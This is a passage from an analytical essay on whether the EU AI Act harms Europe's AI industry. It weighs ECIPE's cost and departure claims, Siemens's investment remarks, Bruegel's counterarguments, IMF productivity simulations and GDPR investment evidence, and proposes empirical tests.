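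The disputed €31 billion total reappeared in March 2026, while Parliament and Council were preparing to negotiate the AI Omnibus. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for a delay and for lighter treatment of AI in machines and medical devices. The total appears only in the article's headline, which an editor may have written. In the text, she gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, which would be €16.5 billion over five years, about half the headline figure.

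Bonefeld-Dahl also estimates that a 50-worker company making a high-risk AI product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The lower initial figure comes from the study that CEPS co-wrote. For the higher one, she cites a 2025 study by the German AI association and lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so she seems to have counted a yearly expense as part of the initial cost. That makes the upper estimate doubtful, but even the lower one is a lot of money for a company of that size.

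### The costs nobody has measured

The dispute over the €31 billion has little bearing on ECIPE's main claim, which concerns dynamic costs such as cancelled investment. Mueller's total excludes the consequences of lost investment, such as slower productivity growth and start-ups leaving. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, which criticises the Commission's figures, deals with individual organisations and leaves the macroeconomic discussion for later. ECIPE could be right or wrong that the Act does far more damage than compliance costs alone, whether those costs are €1 billion or €10 billion a year.

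Two of the available numbers concern firms' reactions. Mueller predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, a figure Bonefeld-Dahl repeats. Mueller attributed the fall to compliance costs, so if he overestimated those costs, he probably overestimated the fall too. In the start-up survey, 16% of companies said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Considering either step is much easier than taking it, and the survey can't show how many companies did so.

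The cost to a single firm matters more to ECIPE's argument than the total for Europe. A fixed cost of €300,000 hardly affects a product that earns €20 million, but it can rule out one that earns €200,000, so firms could cancel many products even if the total cost is modest.

Bonefeld-Dahl describes one such case. Animals kept setting off a factory's safety barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements for documentation, testing and monitoring. The manufacturer spent little or nothing on compliance, but it lost the benefit of the camera. Bonefeld-Dahl, who told the story to win changes to the law, does not name the manufacturer or put a value on the loss. The Omnibus has since moved AI in machinery to a separate set of rules, so a similar company might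 now decide differently.

Researchers can measure such losses once a law has been in force for a while. In studies of the GDPR that Guinea and Sharma cite, economists found that European firms stored 26% less data than American firms two years after it took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The American firms give a rough idea of what European firms would have done without the law. A similar study of the AI Act's high-risk duties cannot be done until they start to apply in December 2027.

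## Whether the Act explains Europe's weakness in AI

Since nobody can yet study the high-risk duties in operation, ECIPE's most direct evidence of lost business is a count of companies that have left Europe. Erixon (2026), in *Europe's AI overregulation*, wrote that 74 European AI companies had left for other regions because of overregulation since legislators decided the Act in spring 2024. After he mentioned the number at an ECIPE event, a listener from the German tech community checked it with his own network of start-ups and reported 136 start-ups that had left Europe in the previous 18 months because the Act was too complex.

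Many European founders register their company abroad but keep their developers at home. Erixon says the founders he discusses moved everything abroad. If he is right, Europe lost the jobs and know-how as well as the registrations.

### The departed companies

Erixon names none of the companies, so nobody else can check them. He also doesn't explain what he counts as an AI company or how he learned why each one left. The two totals may overlap, and they measure different things. Erixon attributes the 74 departures to AI overregulation in general, while the listener attributed the 136 to the Act. The larger total came from one person's network over a shorter period, yet it is almost twice Erixon's, so either Erixon missed most of those departures or the two men used different definitions.

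The counts also need a baseline, because start-ups have always moved to be near customers, investors or buyers. Suppose Europe has 5,000 AI start-ups. If 1% move abroad in a normal year, about 100 would have left in two years without the AI Act, and 74 would be low. If the normal rate is 0.1%, only ten would have left, and 74 would be alarming. Erixon gives neither the number of start-ups nor the normal rate.

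Founders' motives are even harder to establish. A founder who moves to California for its investors may also dislike European regulation, and a survey about the Act encourages founders to give that as the reason. Moving also doesn't free a start-up from the Act's duties on providers unless it gives up the European market, and Erixon does not say how many of the companies did that.

When Erixon wrote the column, the prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose AI models applied, but the high-risk duties did not. Few start-ups sell social scoring or train their own general-purpose models, so most of the companies that left probably had little to comply with yet. Erixon calls the departures "quite a feat" for a law that was not fully in operation.

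His best reply is that companies and investors act on the rules they expect. A start-up that raised money in early 2025 to build hiring software, like its investors, had to assume that the high-risk duties would apply from August 2026, perhaps before its first sale. More than thirty founders and investors warned in an open letter in mid-2025 that the Act would "discourage investment", according to the start-up platform Vestbee. Some early departures are therefore plausible. But if companies left because of the rules they expected, departures should be most common among those that build high-risk systems, which could be checked with a list of the companies that left.

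The column is also hard to reconcile with Erixon's hunch from 2025 that changing the Act alone would do little for the economy. If 136 start-ups left because of the Act, a better Act would have kept them. He could hold both views if the companies were too small to affect Europe's output, but then their departure is weak evidence of economic damage. He could also blame several EU laws together, which fits the 74 departures better than the 136. That explanation is close to the one in CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), which blames fragmented and sometimes poor regulation, an incomplete single market and inefficient institutions.

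### What Siemens said

Erixon's other example is the German engineering group Siemens. He quotes its chief executive, Roland Busch, as saying that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Busch made the remark in an interview at the Hanover trade fair, which Bloomberg reported on 20 April 2026, according to All About Industries. The syndicated version, The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), opens by reporting that Siemens would put the United States and China first if the EU did not change its rules, a condition Erixon leaves out. Parliament and Council were negotiating the Omnibus at the time, so Busch had good reason to make the threat sound serious.

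He blamed both the AI Act and the Data Act, which covers data from connected products. He complained that the AI Act added a layer of oversight to machines that other safety rules already cover. Legislators addressed much of that complaint within three weeks. The Omnibus deal took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into machinery law instead, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*.

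In November, Siemens CEO Roland Busch still called overregulation the biggest obstacle in an interview with Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026). When asked what would help, he named three changes that repealing the AI Act would not bring about: letting manufacturers use data from their own products, protecting trade secrets better, and replacing 27 sets of national rules with one European market.

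Siemens also has commercial reasons to invest in America. Demand for AI data centres has helped its business there, according to trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). In Forsdick's *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (2026), Peter Koerte, who runs a Siemens division, says that American and Chinese companies benefit from huge home markets, while Europe's languages and political systems make it harder to grow. Without knowing Siemens's earlier plans for the €1 billion, it is impossible to say how much of it, if any, the company moved because of the AI Act.

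### Bruegel's case against deregulation

A month before Erixon's column, the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel published *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), which argues the opposite. It finds no convincing evidence that protecting fundamental rights explains Europe's lukewarm performance in AI, and gives three reasons to look for other causes.

Its first reason is that Europe's gap with the United States predates both the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, and the AI Act, which took effect in 2024. Europe accounted for 22% of the world's high-tech research spending in 2003 and 18% in 2013, while the United States accounted for 55% and 53%. European companies had concentrated on mid-tech industries such as cars. This timing shows that the Act cannot have caused the whole gap, but the Act could still make it worse.

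Recent investment figures are at least compatible with that. Bruegel puts private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at $471 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU, a ratio of roughly nine to one. Forsdick reports that in 2025 the United States attracted $285.9 billion and Europe $20.9 billion, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one. But the gap may have widened more because investors put enormous sums into a few American companies than because of anything the EU did.

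China is the second reason to doubt that the Act explains Europe's weakness in AI. Its best models are about two months behind American ones, according to an estimate Bruegel cites, even though Chinese companies must train chatbots on government-approved information, moderate content strictly and limit the data they send abroad. The government also keeps issuing new decrees, which should create the same uncertainty that European companies complain about.

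China is only partly a fair comparison. Its rules mostly govern what chatbots tell the public, whereas the EU's high-risk duties apply to software for hiring, lending or medicine. A Chinese developer can face strict censorship but few obstacles to selling factory software. Chinese companies also have a vast home market, state support and little competition at home from American chatbots. China's example refutes the idea that strict regulation always prevents a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that regulation does no harm, since China might have done better with lighter rules. Strict rules at least did not deter Siemens, since Busch named China as one of the two places where he would rather invest.

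Bruegel's third reason is that energy and finance matter more. In 2024 industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in China, and about half of EU businesses consider energy costs a significant handicap. Energy costs matter a great deal to a company building a data centre, but much less to a ten-person company that writes hiring software and rents its computing power.

Low investment may be a cause of Europe's poor performance in AI, but ECIPE would call it a result of regulation, and the investment totals are consistent with both explanations. China also nearly caught up with America in AI despite having a quarter as much private AI investment, so private money can't be decisive on its own.

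Bruegel concedes that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately and favour large ones, which is much of what ECIPE's authors have argued since 2022. Not all of Bruegel's analysts defend the existing rules, and its paper *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) criticised the Commission's proposals for falling well short of transformative reform.

### How large the effect could be

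*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimates how much the Act could affect productivity. It simulates 31 European countries with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The model multiplies three quantities: the share of work that AI could do, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, and the cost savings. For the United States, Acemoglu estimated these at about 20%, 23% and 15%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%. For Europe, Misch and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.1% over five years.

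They then assumed that regulation halves the share of work AI could do wherever it applies. The AI Act was taken to apply to occupations with high-risk tasks, and to difficult tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, for which people might use the most powerful models. Under this assumption, the Act reduced the productivity gain by about 15%, national rules on who may practise an occupation by about 15%, and privacy laws by 10%. Together, the three reduced it by more than 30%.

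Fifteen percent of 1.1% is about 0.17%, so Europe's productivity would be about 0.17% lower after five years than without the Act. That is small compared to the gap with the United States but large compared to the compliance estimates. In an economy of roughly €18 trillion, 0.17% is about €30 billion a year, while the CEPS assumption about high-risk systems implied a compliance cost of about €1.1 billion.

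The halving is an assumption. Misch and colleagues chose it as a middle case between no effect and a complete block, and they call their scenarios hypothetical. If the Act reduced the use of AI in the affected work by 10% instead of 50%, the loss would be about €6 billion a year. A 2% reduction would be enough to match the €1.1 billion. ECIPE's claim that dynamic costs exceed compliance costs could therefore hold even if the Act deterred few users, provided that the rest of the model is about right. The model leaves out any benefits of the Act, such as greater trust or fewer accidents. It also assumes that AI's abilities stay constant, but they have grown a great deal since 2025, so both the gain and the possible loss may be larger.

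The simulation fits the position of Zach Meyers, who has written about the EU's digital laws for the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. He thinks the Act may dampen investment but will probably have a modest overall effect on productivity. Most AI systems will count as low-risk and be subject to few requirements. Many of the requirements for high-risk systems are flexible. For example, a provider must reduce risks where it reasonably can, rather than remove every risk. Meyers worries more that the debate over the Act distracts politicians from connecting Europe's capital markets, improving digital skills and completing the single market.

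His view depends on officials applying the law sensibly. He warns that the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, which might ruin the business case for a product after investors have funded it, and that national authorities may interpret the same rules differently. The late standards and the slow appointment of authorities give some reason to doubt that the law will be applied well. Even so, his account explains more of the evidence than ECIPE's or Bruegel's, because it allows for harm to some companies without blaming the Act for a gap that is decades old.

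### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR offers a precedent for how investors react to a strict EU law. In *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and two colleagues compared venture deals in EU and American start-ups before and after the law began to apply in May 2018. They used data on 97,717 investments in 24 EU countries and the United States between 2014 and 2019. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year.

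Companies whose business depended on data lost the most, as ECIPE's theory would predict, and so did start-ups raising money for the first time. But the researchers found no statistically significant fall in investment by Europeans, and the American withdrawal eased over time, with some investors returning as junior partners of European ones, who knew the rules better. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the four researchers.

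The GDPR evidence is much better than a list of departures because it includes a comparison group. It makes a similar reaction to the AI Act plausible but doesn't show how large that reaction would be, since the GDPR covers almost any company that handles personal data and the Act's heaviest duties cover a much smaller group. The reported fall also came after the GDPR began to apply, two years after its adoption. If investors treat the AI Act the same way, most of the effect is still to come.

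Early evidence on the AI Act itself is mixed. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the Act, and better results than the United States in AI. More AI inventors also moved from the United States to the EU than in the other direction, the reverse of the brain drain that Bauer and Erixon predicted. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the economy-wide gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to strict regulation.

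Patents are an imperfect measure because they record inventions rather than products on sale. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a database from February 2026 can contain few applications from after August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The findings mostly cover the years when companies were expecting the Act. The EU was also subsidising chips and digital research in those years, which may have hidden some harm.

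Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups show that the number of new ones in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ECIPE would expect this if founders reacted before the proposal became law. But the records end in 2023, and by then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised European energy prices and ChatGPT had set off an investment boom centred on America. Either could have caused the EU's relative decline.

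### Adoption and investment since the Act

ECIPE also predicted that companies would adopt AI later or not at all. But the share of European companies using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years, according to *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026). Adoption might have grown faster without the Act, but there has been no general halt.

Hazan reports that 52% of large companies in Europe use AI but only 17% of small ones, and that the adoption rate in the leading member state is ten times that in the last. The same Act covers every member state, so it can't explain most of the gap between them. Wages may explain part of it. Misch and colleagues found that wages were the main driver of AI adoption in Europe, because employers have more reason to save labour when it is expensive. They would therefore expect adoption to be about five percentage points lower in Europe than in the United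 States even if the rules were identical. The gap between large and small companies fits ECIPE's argument about fixed costs better, although small companies also have less money and fewer specialists.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper on more than 12,000 companies, estimates that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4%, with most of the gain in medium-sized and large companies. An employer that waited two years for legal certainty would miss that gain during those years.

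Private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than the year before, but the number of deals fell from 438 to 392, according to S&P Global (2026). Bruegel could cite the growth in investment, and ECIPE the fall in deals. Neither is a good test of the Act's effect, because a few very large deals can change a total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts such deals at about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide.

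### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Erixon could start by publishing his list. Researchers could then match each company with one of similar age, size and product in a non-EU country such as Britain or Switzerland. They would record whether each company's staff, owners and customers had moved, and ask the founders for their reasons before mentioning any law. If AI companies left the EU no more often than similar ones left Britain, the tally would be much weaker evidence against the Act.

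Investment offers a better test, because the Act regulates some AI companies much more heavily than others. If ECIPE is right, investment should shift from start-ups that build high-risk systems to those that don't, especially around the deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Bruegel's account implies that investment in both groups should follow a similar trend, since energy prices and shallow capital markets affect them alike. The number of companies that receive funding would be a more reliable measure than the total invested.

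The Omnibus allows an earlier test of whether the Act was holding back industrial AI, because it took AI in machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules in 2026 but left AI in medical devices under them. If the Act was holding back industrial AI, investment in AI for machinery should now recover faster than investment in AI for medical devices. Researchers would have to allow for the safeguards that the Commission still has to write for machinery, and for providers who rush stand-alone systems to market before December 2027 to avoid the duties. That rush could look like an investment boom just before the deadline and a slump just after it, even if the Act had no lasting effect.
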